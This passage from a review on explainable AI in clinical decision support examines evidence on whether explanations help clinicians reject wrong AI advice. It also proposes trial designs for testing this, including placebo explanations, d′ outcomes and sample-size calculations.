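total effect = effect of the unexplained alert + effect of adding the explanation

The trial measures only the combined effect of the alert and the list of factors. If 17% of patients would also have died with an unexplained alert, the list added nothing. If 19% would have died, the list accounts for two points of the three-percentage-point drop in deaths. If 15% would have died, the list did harm. Distinguishing these cases would require a group of doctors who receive the same alert without the list.

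The same problem affects *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, an experiment on remote screening. When an AI showed how each feature had contributed to its prediction, participants recommended a confirmatory test for patients without the infection 51% of the time, compared with 30% when they used the Centor score, a conventional points-based rule. Most of this increase may have come from replacing the rule with an AI rather than from the explanations. Participants also recommended the test for these patients 45% of the time when the AI came with figures about its general performance, and the differences between the AI displays were not significant.

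It is also hard to isolate the effect of a new alert in a before-and-after study, because the alert usually arrives with staff training and extra attention to the disease, and any of these could reduce deaths. Comparing staff who read the explanations with those who don't doesn't solve this, because the two groups may already differ. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a before-and-after study of software that assigns shifts, found that nurses who looked at the software's SHAP explanations more often were more satisfied, but the paper notes that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. Only 82 of the 156 nurses viewed the explanations regularly, and the researchers didn't test whether the nurses understood them. Similarly, doctors on a busy ward might open an explanation mainly when they already doubt the alert, which would make explanations appear to cause disagreement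 even if they had no effect.

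## When clinicians find explanations useful

Many papers that present an explanation method never test it on a clinician. Din and colleagues searched five databases for studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI in medical imaging. They found 5,687 unique records, most of which had little to do with the topic, and included 51 studies. They read another 90 papers in full and excluded them because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. That number may understate how many papers skip this test, because the search required words such as "physicians" and "questionnaires" and would have missed papers that presented a new method without mentioning either.

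*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap across health care. Of 274 papers on health applications, 84 had no user study and another 39 did not evaluate the explanation itself. Another 18 used participants who lacked the relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training judging breast cancer predictions. These and other exclusions left 82 papers.

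Most of the studies that do involve clinicians are small. The median in Din and colleagues' review was ten clinicians, and the typical sample in Gambetti and colleagues' review was below 25. Many also bear little resemblance to patient care. Eight of the 51 imaging studies were visual checks by one to three specialists, and 13 were opinion surveys that didn't measure what clinicians did.

Only four studies took place in real or nearly real care, and their results differ. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 cases, and did not change their diagnoses. In another, doctors at three centres became better at grading narrowed neck arteries.

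### Why counting positive studies misleads

Din and colleagues sorted the results of studies that had measured an outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

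"Safety" here means whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting the model's errors. This is the main point of the dispute, but only six of the 51 studies tested it directly; three had good results and three had bad. The other rows look much better for explanations. For example, decisions improved in 23 of 34 studies.

The first reason to doubt that figure is the quality of the studies. Din and colleagues rated 31 as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk. (These add up to 52, so they may have counted one study twice.) Their ratings depend heavily on size, because they counted any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, however well it was designed. But size does matter, because results from small studies vary a lot by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish the ones that happen to come out well.

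The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. The study of 35 neurosurgeons described earlier counts as positive, although nearly all of the gain over working without AI came from the prediction, not the heat map. Din and colleagues also report that 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made to their decisions in response to explanations were for the worse or otherwise incorrect.

An invented example shows how far the wrong comparison can distort a count. Suppose an AI raises doctors' accuracy from 70% to 78%, and its explanations add nothing. Many teams each ask ten doctors to read 20 scans without AI and 20 with explained AI, which makes 200 readings in each condition. If the readings are independent, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far it typically strays by chance) is

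√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ 4.4 points

The true rise of 8 points is about 1.8 standard errors above zero, so about 97% of the teams would find that accuracy rose when clinicians used AI with explanations, and nearly half would find a statistically significant rise. A reviewer who counted these studies would conclude that explanations nearly always help. If the teams had instead compared AI with explanations to AI without them, only about half would have found any rise.

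Overall accuracy can also hide harm. According to Din and colleagues, the studies with mixed results on decisions often found that explanations made decisions more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A study with this pattern would count as positive if it reported only overall accuracy and the model was right often enough.

### Larger studies and the question of trust

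Jackson and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of explanations. They included only studies with at least 30 clinicians, and 13 of these examined how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI. The share of positive results is 38%, compared with 68% for decisions in Din and colleagues' review. With so few studies, the difference could be due to chance, and the two reviews cover different tasks. But a lower share is what we would expect if small samples and comparisons with no AI had inflated Din and colleagues' figure.

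Two of those five improvements are less reassuring because clinicians in the same studies also accepted more of the AI's wrong advice when it came with an explanation, as with explanation Y in the earlier invented example. One other study also found this increase.

The results on trust are mixed as well. Ten studies in Jackson and colleagues' review examined how explanations affected clinicians' trust or similar attitudes, which rose in four studies, fell in three and did not change in three. In two of the studies where trust fell, the explanation accompanied wrong advice, so the fall was a good result. Judging explanations only by whether trust rose would wrongly count these two studies as failures.

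In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on trust specifically. They screened 778 articles and included ten, all with at least a moderate risk of bias. Explanations increased trust in five studies and could raise or lower it in two, depending on factors such as the form of the explanation. According to the abstract, the other three found no effect, but according to the discussion, one of those was inconclusive. The search ended in March 2023, before any of the experiments with language models described earlier.

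The ten studies vary widely in size. One involved two physicians, while the largest surveyed 295 at three hospitals in Taiwan. In that survey, physicians who considered AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use them. Explanations may create trust, but physicians who already like AI may also rate its results as more explainable. None of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would have been appropriate, so even a reliable increase in trust would not show whether patients benefited.

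A meta-analysis would improve on counting studies by pooling their results and giving larger studies more weight, but Din and colleagues judged that the imaging studies differed too much in their tasks, explanations and measurements to pool. Pooling also wouldn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction if most of the studies compare explained AI with no AI. It would only give a more precise estimate of their combined effect.

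### Whether some kinds work better

Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as whether there is one. They consider the evidence weakest for attribution methods, mainly heat maps. These methods appeared in 37 of the 51 studies, and clinicians often rated them well, but the more rigorous studies rarely found that they improved decisions. In one, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. They were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest display, and their trust did not change.

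Another experiment supports this view, although Din and colleagues excluded it from their main analysis because its researchers had designed the explanations by hand. In it, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. Heat maps also did not clearly protect clinicians from biased models in Jabbour's experiment, which, unlike this one, included no specialists.

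Din and colleagues found the most consistently positive results for example-based explanations, which appeared in 11 studies. They suggest that comparing cases makes clinicians think, whereas clinicians can look at a highlighted region passively. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The only low-risk study they cite in support of these explanations is the one with 118 participants who weren't medical experts, and it measured ratings such as trust and satisfaction.

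The two studies with positive safety results had 10 and 16 clinicians and the same lead researcher. In the larger one, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when clinicians saw similar cases. The smaller one presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and clinicians became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. The opposing evidence, rather than any examples, may have produced this improvement. A doctor who reads the case against melanoma has a reason to reject a wrong diagnosis of melanoma, but three similar photographs give her no such reason if the software retrieves only melanomas, as it did in Xu's experiments.

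Din and colleagues also grouped the results in a way that favours example-based methods. They classify prototype models as example-based, but discuss the results of a study of prototypes under attribution methods. In that study, six clinicians became more confident in both right and wrong predictions when they saw prototypes and scores for named attributes. Counting the study as evidence about example-based explanations would weaken the contrast between the two types of method.

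Concept-based explanations appeared in six studies. In the largest, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful in about three-quarters of cases. These explanations named anatomical landmarks and problems with image quality. Two prostate MRI studies suggest that concept-based explanations may be more useful than attribution maps, although the studies also differed in other ways. Ten radiologists in one study rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places, while seven radiologists in the other scored lesions more accurately with interactive concept-based explanations. But in the first melanoma experiment by Chanda's team, dermatologists did not diagnose significantly better when the AI named skin features than when it gave only its diagnosis.

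The reviews therefore give good reason to doubt that heat maps improve decisions, but not much reason to be confident in any replacement.

### When the AI disagrees

Interviews are better suited to finding out when clinicians want an explanation at all. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The staff tried a mock-up of software that predicts viral failure, which means that treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed. The mock-up showed each patient's test results and risk level, and a LIME explanation of the factors behind the prediction. The model wasn't running, and the researchers had chosen the risk levels in advance.

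One participant said they would open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high-risk and they judged the risk to be lower, but probably not if the two assessments matched. Rahman and colleagues, who heard from 14 doctors and nurses in Australian critical care, similarly report that senior clinicians would mainly look at explanations when the AI contradicted their expectations or offered something new.

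This is a sensible way to save time, but it limits which errors an explanation can prevent. Suppose a doctor and an AI each choose between two diagnoses for 1,000 patients. The AI is wrong about 200 patients and the doctor about 230, and both totals include 80 patients whom they both get wrong. They disagree about 270 patients. The doctor is right about 120 of these and the AI about 150.

If the doctor reads explanations only when she and the AI disagree, they can't help the 80 patients whom both have misdiagnosed. When the two disagree, the result depends on how the explanations affect her judgement. If they always persuade her, she gets 800 diagnoses right instead of 770. If they let her see which of the two is right, she gets 920 right. Either way, she would feel that the explanations had helped, because she would mostly be changing her mind for the better. The difference between the two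 results comes from the 120 patients she had diagnosed correctly before she read the AI's reasons.

Clinicians may also use explanations to avoid disagreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a British study of physicians and pharmacists who prescribed cancer drugs. Some skipped the explanations because they found them slow, repetitive or irrelevant. Others misread them or looked to them to confirm what they already thought. This fits Wysocki's suggestion that explanations reassure people who already agree with the software.

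### When they have to justify or act on a prediction

Clinicians also want reasons they can give to other people. The participants in HIV care felt unable to justify acting on a prediction if they didn't know how the software had calculated it, and the prescribers among them worried about authority and liability. One participant said she would probably trust the number more if she understood where it came from.

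Clinicians can also use an explanation to support their side of an argument. A junior doctor in Rahman and colleagues' study expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because colleagues would trust written data over someone's intuition. If that happens, a list of factors would strengthen the position of whoever agrees with the AI, whether or not the AI is right, and a doctor with better judgement might have no comparable evidence to show.

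The third reason clinicians give for wanting explanations is to help them decide what to do next. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study had little use for a risk score because the patient's viral load already showed the risk. The participant wanted to identify something to change. If the software attributed part of the risk to homelessness, the clinic could ask a social worker to look for housing. Another participant said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, fixing that would come first.

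This is the most practical use of explanations in the interviews, and also the most likely to go wrong. LIME's weights, like other feature attributions, describe the model and don't predict what a change in the patient's circumstances would do. A model might give homelessness a large weight because homeless patients in its training records also had more untreated depression. Housing alone might then help less than a clinician would expect from the weight. The danger depends on the action. Arranging a lift to the clinic is cheap and probably does some good even if transport matters less than its weight indicates, but changing a patient's drugs on the same evidence could do harm.

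Some participants asked for information that is much easier to provide. The mock-up numbered each clinic visit instead of dating it, so they couldn't tell when the tests had taken place. One wanted to know the date of an entry about a patient's drug use, since it might be years old. A date could show that a prediction depends on outdated information, even though it doesn't explain how the model works. As with the mistyped lactate result, the clinician would be checking an input against what she knows about the patient.

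Psychologists at a Danish online clinic also wanted explanations that fitted the way they work. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed them for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* while they tried a model on invented patients. The model uses questionnaires to predict which of four treatments, such as those for depression or social phobia, suits a patient. The psychologists valued seeing the factors for and against each prediction, which resembled their own reasoning. They also valued plots of the model's uncertainty.

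They were willing to trust it only for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a warning about suicide risk. They also wanted continuing evidence of how well it performed. Such evidence seems a better basis for trust than the explanation's resemblance to their own reasoning, which is a form of plausibility. The psychologist who interviews the patient after screening also has a chance to correct a bad prediction.

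### When explanations conflict

The Australian clinicians' calm response to conflicting explanations makes more sense given how they would respond to an alert. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation would prompt them to review the patient, or that they would weigh it against everything else they knew. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if its explanation wasn't very good, because finding out what was wrong was the staff's job. If every explanation leads to the same bedside check, it hardly matters that one method lists blood pressure first and another lists heart rate.

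An explanation would matter more if it affected the choice of treatment. For example, a nurse might think of bleeding after reading that an alert came from falling blood pressure, but of pneumonia if it came from breathing rate. But three participants warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said that information out of context might make the doctor less certain.

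Rahman and colleagues used only cases in which the model's alert was correct, to test whether clinicians would dismiss a good prediction because of an imperfect explanation. Clinicians generally did not. But this tolerance could be harmful when an alert is false, because a clinician who isn't troubled by a strange explanation for a correct alert may also ignore a strange explanation that could have revealed a false alert. The researchers recommend studying cases in which the model's prediction conflicts with what clinicians expect.

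They also conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and matter less as clinicians see how well it performs. Experience with the tool was important to 11 of the 14 participants. However, the researchers interviewed people about a prototype on a screen and did not follow them as they used it, so this is a prediction about how trust would develop. If it is correct, explanations have the most influence before a hospital knows how well the model works on its own patients, and a plausible explanation could lead clinicians to trust the model before they have that evidence.

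The need for explanations may also depend on the task and the clinician's experience. A nurse in the study thought a complex explanation was less necessary for a bed allocation than for a pneumonia diagnosis that could be another lung disease. Some participants thought junior staff would benefit most because they are still learning. That is reasonable when the explanation is sound, but junior staff are also the least able to recognise a bad one. In Xu's experiments, written reasons misled medical students more easily than they misled physicians.

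### Liking an explanation and deciding better with it

Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked about both preferences and decisions in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. Their 33 participants were mostly doctors, and 15% were medical students. 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis, including 64% who strongly agreed. Most had little to base this on, since 63% said they had no real experience of AI-based diagnosis.

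The participants then rated eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays, as well as a diagnosis with no explanation. These are some of the average scores, out of 5:

| Display | Easy to understand | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box around the finding | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
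| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Heat maps scored lower than no explanation at all on every measure except completeness. So clinicians who say they want explanations don't necessarily want the kind researchers have tested most. Clinicians preferred a box with a report, which looks like the work of a human radiologist.

For each display, the participants saw one correct and one incorrect diagnosis. Across all the methods, 50% trusted the false diagnoses. Even with the box and report, their favourite, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. The 50% figure is an average over the methods, so it doesn't show whether participants trusted the diagnoses more or less than they would have without explanations. It does show that people who want explanations and receive them can still miss errors.

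In a sample display from the survey, the AI diagnosed atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, but the report beneath the diagnosis described a small pneumothorax, which is air outside the lung, and called the lungs otherwise clear. A doctor who compared the two would notice that the report didn't support the diagnosis, but one who saw only a familiar-looking report might miss the mismatch.

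Other studies also found that people's opinions of explanations don't reliably show how much the explanations help them. In Din and colleagues' review, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood AI outputs better than they did. In another study, ten clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of cases, but they went along with the AI 86% of the time whichever explanation they saw, even though the researchers had included cases the AI misclassified. In a neurology experiment that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts who found the explanations more useful performed worse. In a second study by the British team that examined cancer prescribing, explanations made the 41 practitioners more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

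In Nicolson's experiment with ultrasound images, people who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more, although they may simply have agreed more with a model that was better than they were. Developers can use ratings to find explanations that are confusing or too slow to use, but ratings are weak evidence that an explanation makes decisions safer.

The explanations clinicians want may even conflict with what would protect their patients. Half of the participants in Rahman and colleagues' study wanted explanations to be simple, brief and optional, and one said that people use the tools that take the least effort. By contrast, the British team suggested that software for cancer prescribing should challenge prescribers' habits, propose alternatives and ask them to confirm a decision before it takes effect. In the two imaging studies with positive safety results, clinicians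 also had to do more work, comparing cases or weighing opposing evidence. Staff on a busy ward might well rate such a design poorly or stop using it.

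## Study designs that could settle the question

In most of the experiments that measured clinicians' decisions, something other than the explanation could have caused the result, such as practice, more accurate advice or chance differences between small groups. One large vignette study could rule out most of these causes. Hospitals would then have to test whether its result holds on real wards.

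### Four versions of each case

Clinicians in such a study would judge cases under four conditions: without AI, with the AI's answer alone, with the answer and a faithful explanation, and with the answer and a placebo explanation. A placebo explanation looks as convincing as a real one but contains no information about why the model gave its answer. Like a sugar pill in a drug trial, it lets researchers separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation at all.

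In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used placebo explanations to study how people learn chess. Online workers practised puzzles with an assistant that recommended a move whenever they chose a wrong one. One group got no explanations, another got placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got informative explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The workers then solved new puzzles without help.

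The three groups were about equally satisfied, and people rated the placebos as no less explanatory than the informative explanations. But those who had read the informative explanations scored significantly higher on the new puzzles than those who had read placebos. A survey alone would have missed this difference. The evidence that explanations help at all is weaker, because the informative group did not score significantly higher than the group without explanations. The researchers also discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes.

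A companion paper by the same researchers, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), notes that very few studies of XAI include a placebo group. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) advises researchers to include a group that gets no explanations and, when they compare explanations, a group that gets other ones, such as random explanations. The antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues included a placebo group, but its placebo was so obviously empty that it wasn't a fair match for a detailed explanation.

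With a good placebo, the study could distinguish three accounts of what explanations do. The table lists the results expected under each account, relative to showing the AI's answer alone.

| What explanations mainly do | Result with a faithful explanation | Result with a placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Inform clinicians about the model | Clinicians reject more wrong advice and accept as much right advice | No change |
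| Persuade clinicians | Clinicians accept more advice, right or wrong | The same change |
| Make clinicians slow down and think | Clinicians reject more wrong advice | The same change |

Without a placebo explanation, a study could not distinguish the first account from the third. If the third were correct, a hospital could get the same benefit from a prompt to reconsider, without a faithful explanation. Both accounts would probably be partly correct, and the difference in results between the faithful explanation and the placebo would then measure how much the information itself contributed.

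The condition without AI shows how hard the cases are, so that researchers don't blame the AI for mistakes clinicians would have made anyway.

### Making the two explanations

Researchers can use a real explanation from another case as a placebo. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, did this with written explanations of a model that forecasts a household's electricity use. Their readers were two language models standing in for people, so the results are only weak evidence of how clinicians would respond. The readers estimated the size of the forecast's error correctly 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with one from another week. Their confidence rose slightly with either explanation, although the rise with the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance.

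Clinicians would often notice that a text explanation was borrowed from another patient, for example because it mentions a fever their patient doesn't have. A borrowed heat map would be harder to notice, provided it comes from a patient with the same predicted diagnosis. If the explanation is a list of measurements, researchers could use the patient's own values but choose the ones that a textbook links to the diagnosis, regardless of which ones the model used.

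The placebo should match the real explanation in length, tone and layout. Only in cases where the model is right should researchers also match the two for plausibility, as judged by a separate panel of clinicians. If they included only errors with sensible-looking explanations, they would leave out the odd-looking explanations that are supposed to alert clinicians to errors, which is the benefit the study is trying to measure.

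The faithful explanation is harder to make, because nobody can be sure that a post hoc explanation of a black box is faithful. The safest choice is an interpretable model, whose explanation is its own calculation. If clinicians still accepted the model's errors, better methods for explaining black boxes would probably not solve the problem. Another group could then see a post hoc explanation of a black box that gave the same answers.

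The study needs a real AI system, because one whose answers the researchers invented has no internal workings to explain. Jackson and colleagues found that 12 of the 45 studies in their review used simulated AI. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 papers from their review for using simulated AI.

### Right and wrong advice

The AI has to give the same answer to the same case whether or not an explanation comes with it. Otherwise, a better explanation may come with a better diagnosis, as it did in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. The wording of the answer should stay the same too, because one study in Jackson's review found that clinicians agreed with the AI more often when it told them what to do than when it described its findings neutrally.

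Every condition with AI should include both right and wrong advice, and researchers should report the results for each separately. Only 13 of the 45 studies in Jackson's review did so.

The wrong advice should include several kinds of error, because no explanation can expose them all. A feature attribution could reveal a mistyped lactate result, but not a danger that the model does not account for, such as chemotherapy in the case of CORONET. If all the errors came from shortcuts that the explanation reveals, the study would overstate how well explanations protect against bad advice. The fairest sample would be mistakes that a real model had made on a hospital's own patients.

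### Order and first impressions

Studies that showed everyone the explanation last could not separate its effect from that of practice. The simplest solution is to assign each clinician at random to one condition, but the groups may then differ by chance. In a medical experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), the 61 radiologists who used AI without explanations had an average tenure of 11.9 years, while the 52 who used it with explanations averaged 15.4 years. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it could still affect the results, so researchers should also measure how accurate each clinician is without AI.

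Alternatively, every clinician can work under every condition, in random order and with different patients each time. Nagendran and colleagues arranged their sepsis experiment roughly like this, rotating 24 patients through four conditions. Because each clinician is compared with herself, the study needs fewer clinicians. But she may learn from the explained cases what the model tends to get wrong and use that knowledge in the unexplained ones. This carry-over would make explanations look less useful than they are, and randomizing the order spreads it across conditions without removing it.

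Researchers should also randomize whether clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. If explanations do harm only when clinicians see them first, anchoring is a likely cause, and hospitals could keep the explanations but delay them. If explanations do as much harm after clinicians have committed to an answer, delaying them won't help.

Varying two or more things at once in this way is called a factorial design. It uses participants efficiently because each one counts towards several comparisons. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* used a factorial design with eight groups, varying whether an imaginary sepsis tool explained its decision, whether it gave detailed treatment advice and whether it required the physician's signature. All 292 participants contributed to the comparison of explained and unexplained decisions,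 although the smallest group had only 24 people.

### Choosing the outcome in advance

A study like this could report accuracy, agreement, trust, confidence and speed for several groups of clinicians, and at least one result would probably look good by chance. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* recommends that researchers publicly register their plans before they start, so that they can't choose the most favorable result to report afterwards.

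The main outcome should be the change in d′, the measure of how well clinicians separate right advice from wrong. Another of Lukassen's experiments shows why. The researchers corrupted the inputs to some of the electricity forecasts and asked the same language models which forecasts were reliable. Without written explanations, the models called 95% of the sound forecasts and 70% of the corrupted ones reliable. With explanations, those figures rose to 98.3% and 85%.

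Lukassen and colleagues emphasise that detection of corrupted forecasts fell from 30% to 15%. That is a real harm, but readers' ability to tell good forecasts from bad hardly changed (d′ went from 1.12 to 1.08). The explanations made them more willing to call any forecast reliable (c went from −1.08 to −1.58). Testing only corrupted forecasts would have made explanations appear to worsen judgement, and testing only sound ones would have made them appear to improve it.

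### How many clinicians the study needs

Suppose clinicians reject 50% of wrong advice without an explanation, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60%. They set the significance level at 5% and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the rise is real. The number of wrong-advice decisions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

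where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates. This gives

n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, which they aren't if they come from the same people. A clinician who distrusts AI will reject most of its advice, so her tenth decision adds less information than her first. If each clinician sees m cases with wrong advice, and the correlation between her decisions is ρ, the number of clinicians needed in each group is

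385 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

With a correlation of 0.2, this is about 231 clinicians who see two such cases each, or 108 who see ten.

A correlation of 0.2 may be too optimistic. In the ultrasound experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, two of the ten participants agreed with the model on every image, while another agreed on only about a third. The reported spread implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 when participants saw the estimate alone and roughly 0.2 when they also saw the explanation. These figures come from only ten people and cover agreement with all advice, not just wrong advice.

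The table also shows how many AI-assisted cases each clinician would have to read for the AI's error rate to be realistic.

| Wrong-advice cases per clinician | Clinicians per group, correlation 0.2 | Clinicians per group, correlation 0.4 | Total cases each if the AI is right 80% of the time | Total cases each if it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 231 | 270 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 139 | 200 | 25 | 100 |
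| 10 | 108 | 177 | 50 | 200 |

Few clinicians will read 200 cases for a study, so researchers are tempted to include more errors than the model would make in practice. But clinicians who notice many errors probably become more suspicious than they would be at work, and reject more advice whether or not it comes with an explanation. The study would then measure how explanations affect clinicians who are already suspicious. It is probably better to recruit more clinicians and show each of them few errors. If that is impossible, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to a low or a high error rate and see whether the effect of the explanation differs.

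Adding cases can't make up for having too few clinicians. As m grows, the formula approaches 385ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, a study that assigns each clinician to one condition therefore needs at least 77 clinicians per group, however many cases each one reads.

*Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* (Bauer, 2025) registers a trial that falls short of this number, with only about 50 people planned per group. Physicians and medical students first diagnose heart attacks from ECG recordings without help. The researchers then randomly assign them to see either the AI's estimated probability alone or the probability with Grad-CAM highlights. Random assignment protects the comparison from practice effects, since both groups have had the same practice. But at a correlation of 0.2, a study of this size could detect only increases of about 12 percentage points or more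 in how often people reject wrong advice, unless the researchers use the first round to adjust for differences between people.

The main outcomes in the registry entry are overall accuracy and how closely decisions match the AI's advice. Neither outcome separates cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. The trial also has no placebo group. The entry dates from October 2025, before the trial began, so it gives no results.

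Many studies are small because their designers expected large effects. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat* assumed a difference of 0.85 standard deviations, which 23 people per group are enough to detect. A rise from 50% to 60% is only about 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 18 times as many independent observations.

The main outcome, d′, requires more than 385 decisions because it also depends on how often clinicians accept correct advice, and estimating that rate adds uncertainty. If clinicians accept 90% of correct advice and the study includes four correct pieces of advice for every wrong one, detecting the same improvement as a change in d′ requires about 570 wrong-advice decisions per group, assuming the decisions are independent. This is a large study, but several teams could run it together online.

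### From written cases to the ward

The next step could be a simulation like the one Festor and colleagues ran, but conducted both with and without the explanation. A simulation would add interruptions and time pressure, and researchers could still safely insert dangerous advice.

The hospital could meanwhile run the software silently, so that it analyses real patients but nobody treating them sees the output. This would show how often the model is wrong on local patients and whether its explanations look different when it is wrong. If they look the same, clinicians can't use them to spot errors, and there is little reason to go further. The silent run would also supply real errors for the vignette study.

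A live trial should then change only the explanation. *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT* describes a hospital trial that switched the whole AI on and off. The radiologists already used software that outlined diseased areas of the lung and estimated their extent. For about three weeks in 2022, the software analysed every scan, but for a random half, the radiologists saw a notice in place of the analysis. They knew when the AI was off but not what the researchers were measuring. Another hospital could use the same arrangement but show the AI's answer for every patient and hide the explanation for a random half.

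Randomising by patient is efficient, but it has the same carry-over problem as showing every study condition to each clinician, and staff on a ward also talk to one another. A cluster-randomised trial avoids most of this by assigning whole wards or hospitals to work with or without the explanation. It needs many more patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar treatment and outcomes.

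In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the explanation and switches it on at a randomly chosen time. For example, twelve hospitals might all use an unexplained alert for six months, then add the explanation two at a time, every two months. This could suit hospitals that won't take part unless they eventually get the full product. But staff become more familiar with the alert as the trial goes on, so researchers have to compare hospitals with and without the explanation in the same month. When nobody knows whether the explanation helps, a trial with two parallel groups is simpler and usually easier to interpret.

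### Ethics and learning

Researchers can give volunteers false advice about invented patients and tell them the truth afterwards, but they can't ethically put a wrong diagnosis or a placebo explanation in a real patient's record, where it might lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. In live trials, they can therefore study only the errors the model makes on its own, and compare only explanations they believe to be genuine.

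Hiding an explanation from half of the clinicians is easier to justify, because nobody has shown that patients do better when clinicians see one. The trial could still affect patients, and someone admitted to a ward can't easily opt out of the software its staff use. An ethics committee would have to decide whether notifying patients is enough or each patient must consent. An independent group should also monitor harm and be able to stop the trial.

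The trial should last for months, since clinicians may learn which explanations to distrust or may stop reading them. Each month, researchers could measure how often clinicians accept right and wrong advice and how often they open the explanations. At the end, researchers could remove the explanations from half of the hospitals to test whether clinicians had learned to recognise the model's weak points. If they had, clinicians there should still reject its errors.

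### Measuring what happens to patients

Researchers also need to know which advice was wrong. This is easiest when a later test, such as a biopsy, can settle the diagnosis, but researchers also need to follow up a sample of patients who nobody thought needed the test. Otherwise, they will miss cases in which the AI and the doctor overlooked the same disease. For risk alerts, specialists who can't see the AI's output could review the records, but they won't always be able to tell whether an alert was false.

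Deaths and complications matter most, but a trial that tests only the explanation is unlikely to detect a change in them. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice about 200 of 1,000 patients, and the explanation leads doctors to reject 60% of that advice instead of 50%. That changes 20 decisions, and if one in ten of those changes saves a life, deaths fall by two per 1,000 patients, for example from 17.0% to 16.8%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 550,000 patients per group, even if hospitals didn't differ from one another.

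The main outcome of a live trial should therefore be what clinicians do with right and wrong advice, or a direct result of their decisions, such as a missed fracture or an unnecessary course of antibiotics. The researchers should still record deaths, because detecting a large unexpected harm takes a much smaller trial than detecting a small difference in mortality.

### What reporting standards require

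Trials are useful to other hospitals only if the researchers report what clinicians saw and did. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes three sets of guidelines for different stages: DECIDE-AI for early evaluations in live care, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI for reports of completed trials.

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general standard for randomised trials. None is specifically about explanations, but *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) includes heat maps among an AI's possible outputs. Researchers must therefore describe any heat maps, how the outputs contributed to decisions, and any training that users received. They must also state which version of the model they used, and either analyse its errors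 or explain why they didn't.

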